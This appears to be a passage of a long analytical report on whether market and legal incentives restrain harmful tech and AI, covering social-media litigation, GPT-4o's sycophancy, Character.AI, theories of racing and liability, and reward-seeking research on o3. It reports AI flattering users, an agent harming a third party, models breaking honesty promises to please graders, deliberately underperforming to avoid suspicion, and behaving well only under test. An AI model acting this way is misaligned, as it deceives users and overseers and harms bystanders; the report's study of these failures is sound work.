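A small average effect can matter across a very large population. Suppose Facebook lowers everyone's mood by 0.06 standard deviations and moods follow a bell curve. The share of people more than two standard deviations below the original average then rises from 2.28 to 2.62 per cent. That would be 340,000 more people in severe distress for every 100 million users. This is only an illustration, since nobody knows whether the effect is the same for everyone. The experiments also studied adults, while most of the lawsuits concern children.

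Most of the results show no detectable effect on polarisation, which counts against the view that ranking for engagement divided America. Polarisation was also flat or falling in many countries where people used social media just as heavily, as Zuckerberg noted in his post.

The null results have limits, though. Each experiment changed only its participants' feeds, so it could not detect any effect on what parties and publishers chose to write, which is the kind of effect suggested by the Polish example. Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues also showed that Facebook had introduced emergency measures against misinformation around the 2020 election, so the ordinary feed in the comparison contained less misinformation than usual. Piccardi's team changed the amount of hostility in feeds directly and did find an effect, which they compared to about three years of the national trend.

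### The trials of 2026

For most of this period, American law protected the platforms through Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which shields them from liability for what their users post. Lawyers for injured users got around it by suing over design features, such as videos that play automatically one after another.

The first such case to reach a verdict was brought by a 20-year-old woman, known in court as KGM, who said she had become addicted to social media as a child and that this had worsened her mental health. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial. On 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in harming her. ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) puts the award at $3 million in damages and $3 million in punitive damages. Meta and YouTube have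 appealed. Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) reports a verdict against Meta in New Mexico on 24 March.

Six million dollars is a small sum for Meta, but thousands of similar cases were waiting, and 3,000 awards of that size would come to $18 billion. The states had a larger claim. Mekelburg (2026), in *Meta Stares Down Trillion-Dollar Threat as Landmark Social Media Trial Begins*, reported the opening of their trial on 18 August. Eight days later, before Zuckerberg could testify, Meta agreed to pay $16.68 billion (Jones (2026), *Meta reaches $16.68 billion settlement over social media harms to children*) and add child-safety measures, settling the claims of 47 states (PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026)). On 30 October, during jury selection, it also settled with the plaintiff in the second Los Angeles case, which left Snap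 as the only defendant (Law360's *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial*).

Meta made a profit of $62 billion in 2024, so the settlement with the states cost a little over three months' earnings. It also came late. Seventeen years passed between the first like button and the first verdict, and at a discount rate of 7 per cent, a payment due in 17 years is worth less than a third of its amount today. Few executives in 2009 are likely to have considered it.

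Still, these sums are large enough that a board has to notice them. In October a separate privacy case, unrelated to how feeds rank posts, ended with an order for Meta to pay New Mexico $25 billion (PBS News' *Meta must pay New Mexico $25 billion, its biggest fine ever* (2026)). If the conditional version of the incentive argument is right, Meta will now design its products more carefully. It is too early to tell, and because the settlement requires some changes, it will be hard to say how many Meta would have made voluntarily.

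### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version flattered people. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April and published an unusually candid explanation a few days later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). (Sycophancy is the researchers' word for telling users what they want to hear.)

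OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

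A hypothetical example shows how that can happen. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings give the honest answer 5 and the flattering one 9.

| Weight on main signal | Weight on thumbs | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 7.4 | 6.6 |
| 60% | 40% | 6.8 | 7.2 |

Flattery wins as soon as the thumbs count for more than a third of the total. Nobody has to choose flattery, and nothing in either signal looks wrong when examined separately. (Training of this kind may also teach a model to seek reward for its own sake, a problem that frontier developers have since studied.)

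OpenAI had several chances to notice the model's sycophancy before release. The model did well on automated tests, but none of them measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. A small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it, but some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI weighed these testers' impressions against the good results and released the model, a decision it now calls "the wrong call". In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

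The knowledge condition failed here, and more testing of the same kind would not have fixed that. The test with real users measured whether people liked the model, and people like being flattered, so flattery could only have counted in the model's favour.

This is one of the better cases for the moderate version of the argument. OpenAI corrected its mistake faster than any company in the earlier cases, and without a lawsuit or a regulator's intervention. It saw the problem within two days, changed the model's instructions on the Sunday night and had restored the old version by about Tuesday. It then promised to let concerns about a model's personality block a release, even when the numbers look good.

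OpenAI could withdraw the April update quickly because the flattery was blatant, and users were posting absurd examples within hours. A milder version might have lasted for months. The earlier version of GPT-4o that OpenAI restored also led to a lawsuit. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide two weeks before the update, and his parents blame his conversations with that earlier version. OpenAI denies responsibility. That August, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a less effusive model, and many customers protested because they liked the old one. Companies should normally listen to such complaints, and OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers within days.

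### Character.AI

Noam Shazeer left Google in 2021 after it declined to release a chatbot he had developed, according to Quartz. He and fellow Google engineer Daniel De Freitas founded Character.AI, where users talk to chatbots that play real or fictional characters. The condition about all actors failed because a builder who disagreed with Google's caution could resign and release the product through another company.

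In February 2024 Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after months of intense conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued that October. Garcia (2025) testified to the Senate that the company had "intentionally designed" its chatbots to hook children, by making the chatbots seem human, mirror users' emotions and encourage long conversations. Other families also sued, and one alleged that a chatbot had encouraged a 17-year-old to harm himself and had suggested that killing his parents was a reasonable response to limits on his screen time. In November 2025, after a year of lawsuits, Character.AI stopped under-18s from holding open-ended conversations with its characters. Character.AI and Google settled with several families in January 2026 (Fortune, 2026).

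No court ruled on what caused these deaths, and the families' account of the company's motives remains an allegation. State attorneys general have since made a similar allegation, telling the bankruptcy court that the company had marketed the product as harmless while knowing that it "posed serious safety risks" (Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026)).

The order in which people received and paid money is better documented:

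| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2024 | Sewell Setzer dies |
| August 2024 | Google pays $2.7 billion to license the technology and rehires both founders |
| October 2024 | Garcia files the first lawsuit |
| January 2026 | Character.AI and Google settle with several families |
| October 2026 | Character.AI files for bankruptcy with more than $50 million of debt |
| December 2026 | Bidders offer over $52 million for its assets |

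Character.AI's investors received $88 a share from the Google deal, about two and a half times the price at the last funding round (*Google Gets Character.AI Co-Founders*). Character.AI had raised only about $150 million in total. Thirty of its roughly 130 staff went to Google with the founders, and Shazeer now helps to lead work on Gemini, Google's main AI model. The deal came nearly three months before the first lawsuit.

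In August 2024, people outside Setzer's family and the company may not have known about his death, so the price Google paid is weak evidence of how buyers regard harm. The company's later fundraising talks are better evidence. *Character.AI in Talks to Sell or Raise Money*, by Mascarenhas, Huang and Pau, reports that in mid-2025, when the lawsuits were well publicised, the company was discussing a new investment of a few hundred million dollars at a valuation of more than $1 billion. These were only talks, but at least some investors were apparently willing to consider investing.

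Character.AI's founders and investors took out most of the company's wealth before anyone demanded compensation, which lowered *W* in the formula for when release is profitable. The bids of December 2026 come to about 2 per cent of what Google paid. Garcia could still sue Google and the two founders as well as the company, and Google joined the settlements. But a family with a weaker lawyer or a later claim may have only a bankrupt company to sue.

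Character.AI's chatbots cost far more to run than users paid, so the company's bankruptcy may not show that the market punished a dangerous product. *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the company admitted its business was unsustainable even without its legal problems. A court filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) lists high costs first, then "potential litigation related liabilities". The chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026).

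Customers do not seem to have punished the company, which had more than 20 million monthly users when it failed. The harm contributed to that failure through courts and state officials, so the case supports the conditional version of the argument more than the belief that markets punish harm. The support is modest, because a harmless company with the same costs would probably have failed too.

A company called Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won the bankruptcy auction for the Character.ai app with an offer of more than $32 million, while Disney offered $20 million, mainly for a licence to some of the technology (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026)). The winning bid includes $24.7 million in cash for a platform with 21 million accounts, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy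 auction* (2026). The sale excludes accounts belonging to under-18s. A judge will consider the sale on 7 and 8 December. If the judge approves it, the chatbots will keep running, and the new owner will probably owe the earlier victims nothing, because buyers in such sales usually take the assets free of claims against the old company.

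## The debate about AI developers' incentives, 2013 to 2026

Character.AI's chatbots could harm their users. Since at least 2013, researchers have debated whether developers would release AI that could harm everyone, and several cite the cases described above as evidence.

### Why anyone would release a power-seeking system

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith worries about misaligned AI, but he takes the incentive argument seriously. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), he considers AI systems that make plans, understand how the world works and, because power is useful for almost any objective, try to gain power their developers never meant them to have. He asks why anyone would release such a system.

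He concedes a lot to people like LeCun. If nobody could build a plane that reliably stayed in the air, people would stop flying. A cleaning robot that killed cats would not sell, so a badly chosen objective would usually make a robot unprofitable. Failures also lead to lost orders and new regulation, as Boeing found, and a large enough failure would hurt the developers and their families.

These incentives keep obviously bad products off the market. Carlsmith worries about systems that behave well enough to be attractive. Developers judge a system by its behaviour in tests, but they can't test every situation it will meet after release. A system that can recognise a test may have a reason to behave well until its release, if release would give it more influence. Careful, self-interested developers will still release some dangerous systems if systems that pass the tests are much easier to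 build than safe ones.

He illustrates this with a hypothetical in which scientists breed chimpanzees much cleverer than humans, keep them in a laboratory and reward them with food for solving problems. The chimpanzees can design vaccines and plan military campaigns, but they don't care about people and would seize power if it got them more food. When a pandemic starts, the pressure to use them is enormous. Politicians and companies that refuse their help lose to those that accept it, and each new use gives the chimpanzees a little more influence.

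A developer who suspects the danger might also go ahead, hoping to profit before the trouble starts or to contain it. And a system could escape during testing without anyone choosing to release it. In 2021 Carlsmith put the chance of a catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5 per cent, and a year later he put it at more than 10 per cent.

### A 1 per cent risk weighed against a career

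Most of the developers Carlsmith describes don't know that their system is dangerous. In *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022), Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, argues that knowing might not stop them. In one of her examples, a person must either release the largest model so far or cancel the project, which would badly damage their career. The person thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that this model is the one that threatens humanity. They value humanity's future a lot, but less than ten times as much as their own career.

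If this person values humanity's future at *F* and their career at *C*, releasing the model gives them an expected loss of 0.01 × *F*. If *F* is 10*C*, that loss equals a tenth of their career's value, so they will cancel only if they would lose less than that by cancelling. Someone who stood to lose their whole career would cancel only if they valued humanity's future at more than 100 times that career.

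Fear of dying changes AI developers' incentives less than one might expect. American regulators value a life at somewhat more than $10 million, based largely on the extra pay people accept for dangerous work. At that rate, a 1 per cent chance of dying is equivalent to losing a little over $100,000, far less than a leading AI researcher can earn in a year.

Competition further weakens the reason to cancel. If the person is 90 per cent sure that a rival will release an equally risky model anyway, cancelling lowers the danger by only 0.1 percentage points, so they would have reason to cancel only if they valued humanity's future at more than 1,000 careers. Grace also notes that the harm may be decades away, in which case the timing condition fails too.

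Customers face the same choice on a smaller scale. In another of her examples, someone can hire an AI lawyer for $100 or a human one for $10,000. They believe that relying on such systems is gradually taking power away from humanity, and they care about that, but hiring the AI saves them $9,900 and adds almost nothing to the problem.

These cases are invented, so they show that developers could know about the danger and still have the incentive, but not how often that would happen. Later the same month, *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) gave an economic argument for the other side. A system that pursues a goal single-mindedly would often do things its user didn't want, long before it threatened anyone else. Employers tend to prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company's success in unforeseen ways, and buyers of AI might have the same preference.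 Developers would then have a commercial reason to build less dangerous systems. Grace admits that they would still build systems that are more single-minded than is good for society, because some of the side effects would fall on other people.

Grace imagined a market in which most customers wanted tools that turn one thing into another, such as a description into a picture, and few systems acted on their own. In 2026, however, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI were giving their models increasing access to websites and accounts, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*. In Australia, an AI agent asked to get its user into a full fitness class allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another customer. Grace may still be right that buyers will avoid the most single-minded agents, but this agent got its user what he wanted by harming someone else.

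### The race model

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, worked out what competition does to safety in a simple mathematical model. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, set it up as follows:

- There are *n* teams racing to build the first powerful AI.
- Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*. A high *μ* means that skill matters more than cutting corners.
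- Each team chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its "enmity" towards rivals. At *e* = 1, losing the race is as bad as a disaster.

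The model then looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing its own.

Suppose two teams have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.2 out of a possible 2, and *e* = 1. If both know these numbers, the weaker team can overtake only by setting its safety more than 0.3 below the leader's. It has nothing to lose, so it will do this whenever that leaves it some chance of success. The leader can prevent this only by cutting its own safety to 0.3, because the weaker team would then have to go below zero. The leader then wins, with a 70 per cent chance of disaster. In general, a leader ahead by Δ can maintain a safety level of Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1, without being overtaken.

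If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses *s* = *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1), which here is half of *c*. The leader sets its safety at 0.75, and the risk falls to 25 per cent. If the teams don't even know their own capabilities, both choose *μ*/(*en*), which here equals 1, and there is no risk.

The first row below shows the risks their formulas give, averaged over every pair of capabilities the two teams might have. The other rows change one number at a time.

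| Race | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, *μ* = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Weaker enmity (*e* = 0.1) | 0% | 10% | 5% |
| Skill matters less (*μ* = 1) | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Armstrong and his co-authors were surprised that information made the race more dangerous. A team that knows a rival is close behind has to cut safety precautions to stay ahead, while a team that knows nothing gains less on average from cutting them. When enmity between teams is weak, knowing everyone's capability can be safer than knowing only one's own, but knowing nothing is still the safest. Companies that publish test scores for each new model are probably closest to the case where every team knows everyone's capability.

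This information is about the teams' progress, since every team in the model already understands the danger perfectly. If there is a disaster, the winner also loses everything it hoped to gain. The incentive argument requires that developers know the danger and stand to lose from a disaster. Both conditions hold in the model, and the teams take the risk anyway.

The results depend heavily on a few assumptions. The model assumes that any gain in safety reduces speed by an equal amount, which is wrong if safety work also makes the product better. It also assumes that only the first AI matters, so nobody can profit from coming second with something more reliable. At *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. That may describe enemies at war, but hardly two software companies if the disaster is human extinction. Some risk remains even at *e* = 0.1, however. The model also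 has no regulators, courts or customers. Carlsmith points out that drug companies compete fiercely to be first without an obvious race to the bottom on safety, perhaps because the law and the market have set a high enough minimum.

### Regulation and early tests

Narayanan and Kapoor, in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, agree that races to the bottom are extremely common. Their examples include clothing factories, meatpacking, mining, steamboats and early aviation. In each industry, they argue, companies could make others bear the consequences of poor safety, and customers couldn't judge safety for themselves. Once regulation made the companies bear those consequences, the race ended. This is the conditional version of the incentive argument, and the steamboat law of 1852 supports it fairly well. But DuPont was subject to both regulation and liability and still found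 it profitable to pollute.

Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison between transport and social media helps to explain the difference. A crash is easy to trace to a product, while researchers still disagree about the harm from social media feeds. Transport has also had more than a century to develop safety standards. TikTok's success pushed its competitors to rely more on recommendations, and regulators were slow to act. They expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. Misaligned AI that hid what it was doing would presumably resemble social media, at least until the damage was obvious.

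Some writers doubt that companies would give important work to an AI system that takes instructions too literally. A robot told to fetch paper clips as quickly as possible might steal them or ignore traffic laws, and its owners would shut it down and redesign it. Companies give a system important work only after it has done well at less important work, so an overly literal one should fail early.

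Carlsmith would agree about this robot, but he is concerned about the system that passes its tests. Narayanan and Kapoor call deception "a mere engineering problem" and argue that developers can examine a system's internals and use other AI to catch it lying. Carlsmith had already argued that training a system not to lie may only teach it to avoid lies that people detect. If newer models misbehave less in tests, they may be safer, or they may be better at recognising tests. The disagreement is mainly about how well developers can tell which explanation is correct.

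Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their argument, and they admit that a company could be so large that its failure would bring down much of society. They see little reason for a race between countries, because a country that neglects safety will mostly suffer the accidents itself. In their view, this is why there was an arms race in nuclear weapons but not in nuclear power. This reasoning is weaker for anything that can copy itself across a border, as the 1977 influenza did.

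In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan oppose broad restrictions on what AI companies can release. They prefer resilience measures, such as better computer security for hospitals and tighter screening of orders for synthetic DNA. They see an advantage in these measures imposing no costs on AI companies. The measures could reduce the damage from a dangerous release, but they would leave developers' incentives unchanged, and the public would pay for much of the protection. Kapoor and Narayanan also acknowledge that governments have so far done little of this work.

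### Making developers pay for near misses

The economist Robin Hanson is more confident that markets and existing law will keep AI under control. He expects many organisations to supply AI, and law and competition to push each of them to make it behave. *Robin Hanson on AI and existential risk* (2023) quotes him stating the cost condition outright. He says of alignment mistakes that "it is these organizations and their customers who mostly pay the price", which gives the organisations good reason to test for them. Hanson grants that firms sometimes cheat customers or pollute, but calls such cases rare. Even if they are, a single case can do great harm, as leaded petrol did.

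Hanson also observes that large organisations are in a sense more intelligent than any person, yet competition keeps them tolerable. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* accepts part of this comparison but replies that AI will be much more intelligent than any organisation.

Despite his confidence, Hanson has proposed a liability rule for people who don't share it. It targets "foom", a scenario in which an AI improves itself so fast that its owners lose control. For every such catastrophe, he argues in *Foom Liability*, there should be many near misses, and heavy penalties for those would make developers guard against the worst case too. Developers would be strictly liable, meaning that they pay even if they were careful, and would have to carry insurance. The damages would be

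*D* = (*M* + *H*) × *F*^*N*

where *H* is the harm to the victims, *M* and *F* are numbers that lawmakers choose, and *N* counts how many of eight warning signs contributed to the harm. The signs include self-improvement, deliberate deception, negligent monitoring by the owner and the AI fighting its owner for control. With *M* at $1 million and *F* at 3, an AI that did $10 million of harm would cost its owner $11 million if none of the signs contributed, $891 million if four did and $72 billion if all eight did. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic writers on AI, said he could see the rule helping if it applied worldwide.

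The law professor Gabriel Weil has developed the same idea in more detail. He says in AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024) that if a company's AI killed a million people, the damages would bankrupt the company and exceed any plausible insurance policy. This limit on what a company can pay is the cap at *W* in the formula for when release is profitable. Weil proposes that in cases that could easily have been much worse, courts add punitive damages to the compensation for the actual harm.

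Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, gives the example of an AI that runs a drug trial. It has trouble finding volunteers, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. The drug injures 100 people, who each suffer $100,000 of harm. A court finds that using this AI carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, or $2 billion in expectation. That $2 billion would be divided among the victims, so each would receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

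That is 200 times the compensation, and Weil admits that American courts resist such high multiples. They also normally require malice or recklessness. A jury would have to estimate the chance of something that never happened, but Weil replies that any policy on AI risk needs such an estimate, and that a jury would at least have seen how the system failed.

An award of $2 billion is also too small unless nearly every system this risky causes a near miss that leads to a court case. If only one in ten did, the developer would expect to pay $200 million for a risk that costs society $2 billion. The award would have to rise to $20 billion to make up the difference, and many firms could not pay that either. Weil acknowledges that his approach works badly if near misses are unlikely. The approach also can't cover harm that comes through a long chain of causes, as when one company's published model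 helps a rival to catch up and a third company then cuts safety to stay ahead.

Compulsory insurance would make developers pay earlier. Weil suggests requiring more cover for more capable models, so that a company could release its system only if it convinced an insurer to cover it or raised enough capital of its own. Trout (2024) proposes a government insurance programme that would charge developers a risk-based fee for each large training run. Developers would owe the fee whether or not anything went wrong, which deals with both the timing condition and the shortage of near misses. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) recommends combining strict liability for some AI harms with compulsory insurance for some uses.

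### Liability law and insurance in late 2026

Current American law includes little of what Weil wants. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to hold AI makers strictly liable if they consider AI socially useful. Victims would then have to prove negligence in how a company tested, released or monitored its system, which is hard because nobody has yet settled what reasonable care means for AI. Calo still thinks negligence law can improve safety, as it has in computer security. OpenAI alone faced about a dozen lawsuits over harm that people blame on ChatGPT.

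The European Union has gone further by updating its product liability rules, which date from 1985. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt the new directive. Under it, a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand will be liable for injuries even if it was not at fault, but not for lost money, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026). The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, that dealt specifically with AI. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, reports that recent incidents with AI agents have renewed calls for AI-specific liability rules, including for harm done during testing. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, describes a split among European lawmakers over whether to bring them back.

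Many American insurers are trying to avoid the risk. Ordinary business policies used to cover losses involving AI because they didn't mention it. In January 2026 the organisation that drafts the industry's standard forms introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI (Lyons 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). The broadest clause removes cover for injury and damage "arising out of" such systems. Narrower ones apply only to claims such as defamation, or only to a firm's products and finished work (Jergler 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*).

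By August there were 2,369 records of these exclusions in force and no state-approved product to replace the missing cover, according to Rosanes's *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (2026). Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* reports that some British insurers have instead started to cover AI explicitly.

Lyons gives a reasonable explanation for the insurers' caution. A faulty AI inspector on a production line can approve thousands of defective items before anyone notices, and the claims will all arrive together. Insurers, like the buyers of mortgage securities, are safest when losses are independent. They also have little history of losses to base a price on.

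These policies mostly protect businesses that use AI, so the exclusions provide little direct evidence of what cover a frontier developer can buy. But they suggest that compulsory insurance would be hard to introduce. Hartford inspected boilers because it insured them, and an insurer that excludes AI has no similar reason to inspect AI systems. If no insurer would cover a frontier model, Weil's rule would ban it unless its developer was rich enough to insure itself.

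Liability in one country also has little effect on the race. Malo Bourgon, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that some liability made sense but would not ultimately remove the incentive to race for superintelligence (transcript at openparliament.ca).

### Greed or self-deception

Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares think rational self-interest gets too much attention in this debate. In *Making Sense of the Death Race*, they accept that it explains some behaviour. For example, an engineer may expect the world to end whatever he does, and prefer to be rich and admired until then. But they think self-deception explains more.

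Yudkowsky and Soares attribute this partly to people getting used to danger. Engineers usually design a bridge so that its chance of serious failure over fifty years is below 1 in 100,000, while some AI executives calmly give odds of catastrophe at least ten thousand times higher. They also point to the optimism of people attempting something for the first time, who often have a favourite idea that nobody can yet test. Finally, they suspect that many developers repeat the arguments about extinction without really expecting to die.

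Their historical examples include Max Valier, an Austrian rocket pioneer. Like the steamboat engineers, he had strong personal reasons to be careful, but his experimental engine exploded and killed him in 1930. His apprentice later developed better precautions.

There may also be a selection effect. People who took the danger most seriously in 2015 did not found AI companies, so the companies were led by people who had convinced themselves that it would be all right. Carlsmith compares a similar effect to the "winner's curse" at auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. Even if developers' estimates of the danger are right on average, the first to release a risky system will probably be one who underestimates the danger.

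Yudkowsky and Soares have talked to many of the people involved, but they are guessing at what those people privately believe. The study of bankers' house purchases is better evidence of self-deception or honest error, because it looked at what the bankers did with their own money.

If developers underestimate the risk of a disaster, larger penalties will achieve less than Hanson and Weil hope. A developer who puts the chance of a disaster at a tenth of its true value will treat a $2 billion penalty as if it were $200 million. Compulsory insurance has an advantage here because the insurer sets the premium using its own estimate of the risk.

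## Frontier AI developers, 2023 to 2026: what they believed and what they did

Many builders in the earlier cases played down the dangers of their products, but the leaders of the frontier AI developers have often warned about theirs. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. All three companies have since built far more capable models.

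### What their leaders believe

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in a 2023 podcast interview that the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe might be between 10 and 25 per cent, counting both people misusing AI and AI that nobody could control. In September 2025 he gave 25 per cent. Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, has said 10 to 20 per cent. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, calls the risk "non-zero" and declines to give a number.

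Nobody has a reliable way to calculate these figures. Some critics treat them as advertising, because saying that a product could end civilisation implies that it is very powerful. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, acknowledges that people accuse Anthropic of hype when it talks about risk. If the leaders mean what they say, the knowledge condition holds only in part, because they know that AI may be dangerous but not which model will be. Steamboat owners similarly knew that boilers exploded but not which boiler would explode next.

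LeCun's advice not to build unsafe systems is little help to developers who think their system will probably be safe. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explains why he builds AI despite the risk. He argues that the risk depends on how carefully developers train and test their models, so they are not rolling dice with fixed odds. He thinks a careful company can make the whole industry safer by example, and he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He also believes people can build AI safely, but says that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

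Suppose, to use invented numbers, that five companies are building AI and the chance of a catastrophe is 20 per cent. Each company believes that if it dropped out, a less careful rival would take its place and the chance would rise to 22 per cent. Each therefore has an unselfish reason to stay. If all five stay for this reason, the chance remains 20 per cent, although it would be close to zero if they all stopped. They could all be right about these figures, but each also stands to earn a fortune by staying, which makes it easy to overestimate how much worse the replacement would be.

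### What staff told Axios

Employees seem to be more worried than their leaders. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that many employees of the two companies no longer believe the companies can safely release their strongest models. According to more than two dozen sources, these models are far more powerful than the public ones and have been difficult, perhaps impossible, to control in internal tests. Some insiders think researchers can fix the problem, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

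Mills found employees who feared that executives would choose profit over safety, or who thought executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. The sources are anonymous, and the most worried people are probably the most willing to talk to a reporter. But if these employees are right, the condition on decision-makers has failed, because the people who best understand the danger are not the ones making the decisions.

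OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, and that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". A company can withhold a model from customers and still use it to write code and train its successors, so the model may do harm before the company sells it.

Anthropic has rules meant to stop bad news from getting lost inside the company, as it did at Boeing. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary policy for managing catastrophic risks, allows staff to report breaches anonymously and requires that at least 200 employees receive unredacted reports on the risks of the company's models. Until July 2026, Anthropic had promised these reports to everyone with ordinary clearance. It attributed the change to its growth and the sensitivity of some of the information.

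### How training can reward pleasing the grader

In reinforcement learning, a grader, usually a program or another AI model, scores the model's outputs using a proxy for what the developer wants. OpenAI's update to GPT-4o showed that a model can become flattering when the proxy is users' approval. A model can also learn the more general habit of working out what the grader rewards and producing it.

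Such a habit can spread quickly. Suppose a model cheats in 1 per cent of its answers, cheating earns twice the reward of honest work, and each round of training multiplies both kinds of answer in proportion to their reward. The ratio of cheating to honest answers starts at 1 to 99 and doubles every round. After ten rounds it is 1,024 to 99, so the model cheats in about 91 per cent of its answers. Real training is less regular, but it also favours the answers that earn more reward.

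A developer may not notice, because a model that follows the grader and one that does what the developer intends will behave identically whenever the grader rewards the right thing. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart. They work at OpenAI and at Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive AI. They did not want to put the grader's preferences in the model's instructions, since a capable model might take that as a test. Instead they used extra training to change what the model believed:

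1. They made two copies of the same model.
2. They trained one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task, while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty. The other copy's documents reversed the two.
3. They gave both copies a task that the model could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.
4. They compared how often the two copies broke the promise.

They did this with checkpoints of OpenAI's o3, which are versions saved at different stages of training.

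| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint broke the promise about as often before seeing any of the documents as after. Its honesty therefore seems to have depended on whether it predicted that honesty would score well. In 14 coding tests, later checkpoints also agreed more with the grader on trivial style choices, such as whether to use double quotation marks. When the documents described a disagreement that did not involve the grader, the results changed much less during training.

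Training a model to cheat on tests seems to make it shift its behaviour further towards what the grader prefers. Højmark and colleagues also tested a version of gpt-oss-120b, another OpenAI model, that other researchers had trained to cheat. Its behaviour shifted towards the grader's preference by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

These o3 checkpoints had received no safety training, so the results don't show how the released model behaved. The trend was also stronger on some tests than on others. But more safety training may not remove the habit, because a model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward gets full marks, leaving nothing to penalise. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's records in which a model obtained the answers to a test without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect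 score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many settings, including seeking reward. Suppose a developer can run 10,000 rounds of training. If the rounds are spread evenly over ten kinds of task, a trick that works on only one kind is practised for 1,000 rounds. If they are spread over 1,000 kinds, the trick is practised for only ten rounds, while guessing what the grader will reward is practised for all 10,000 in both cases.

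Developers vary the training because customers want a model that can do many jobs. This sensible commercial decision may encourage a trait that neither the developers nor their customers want.

### Penalties on written reasoning

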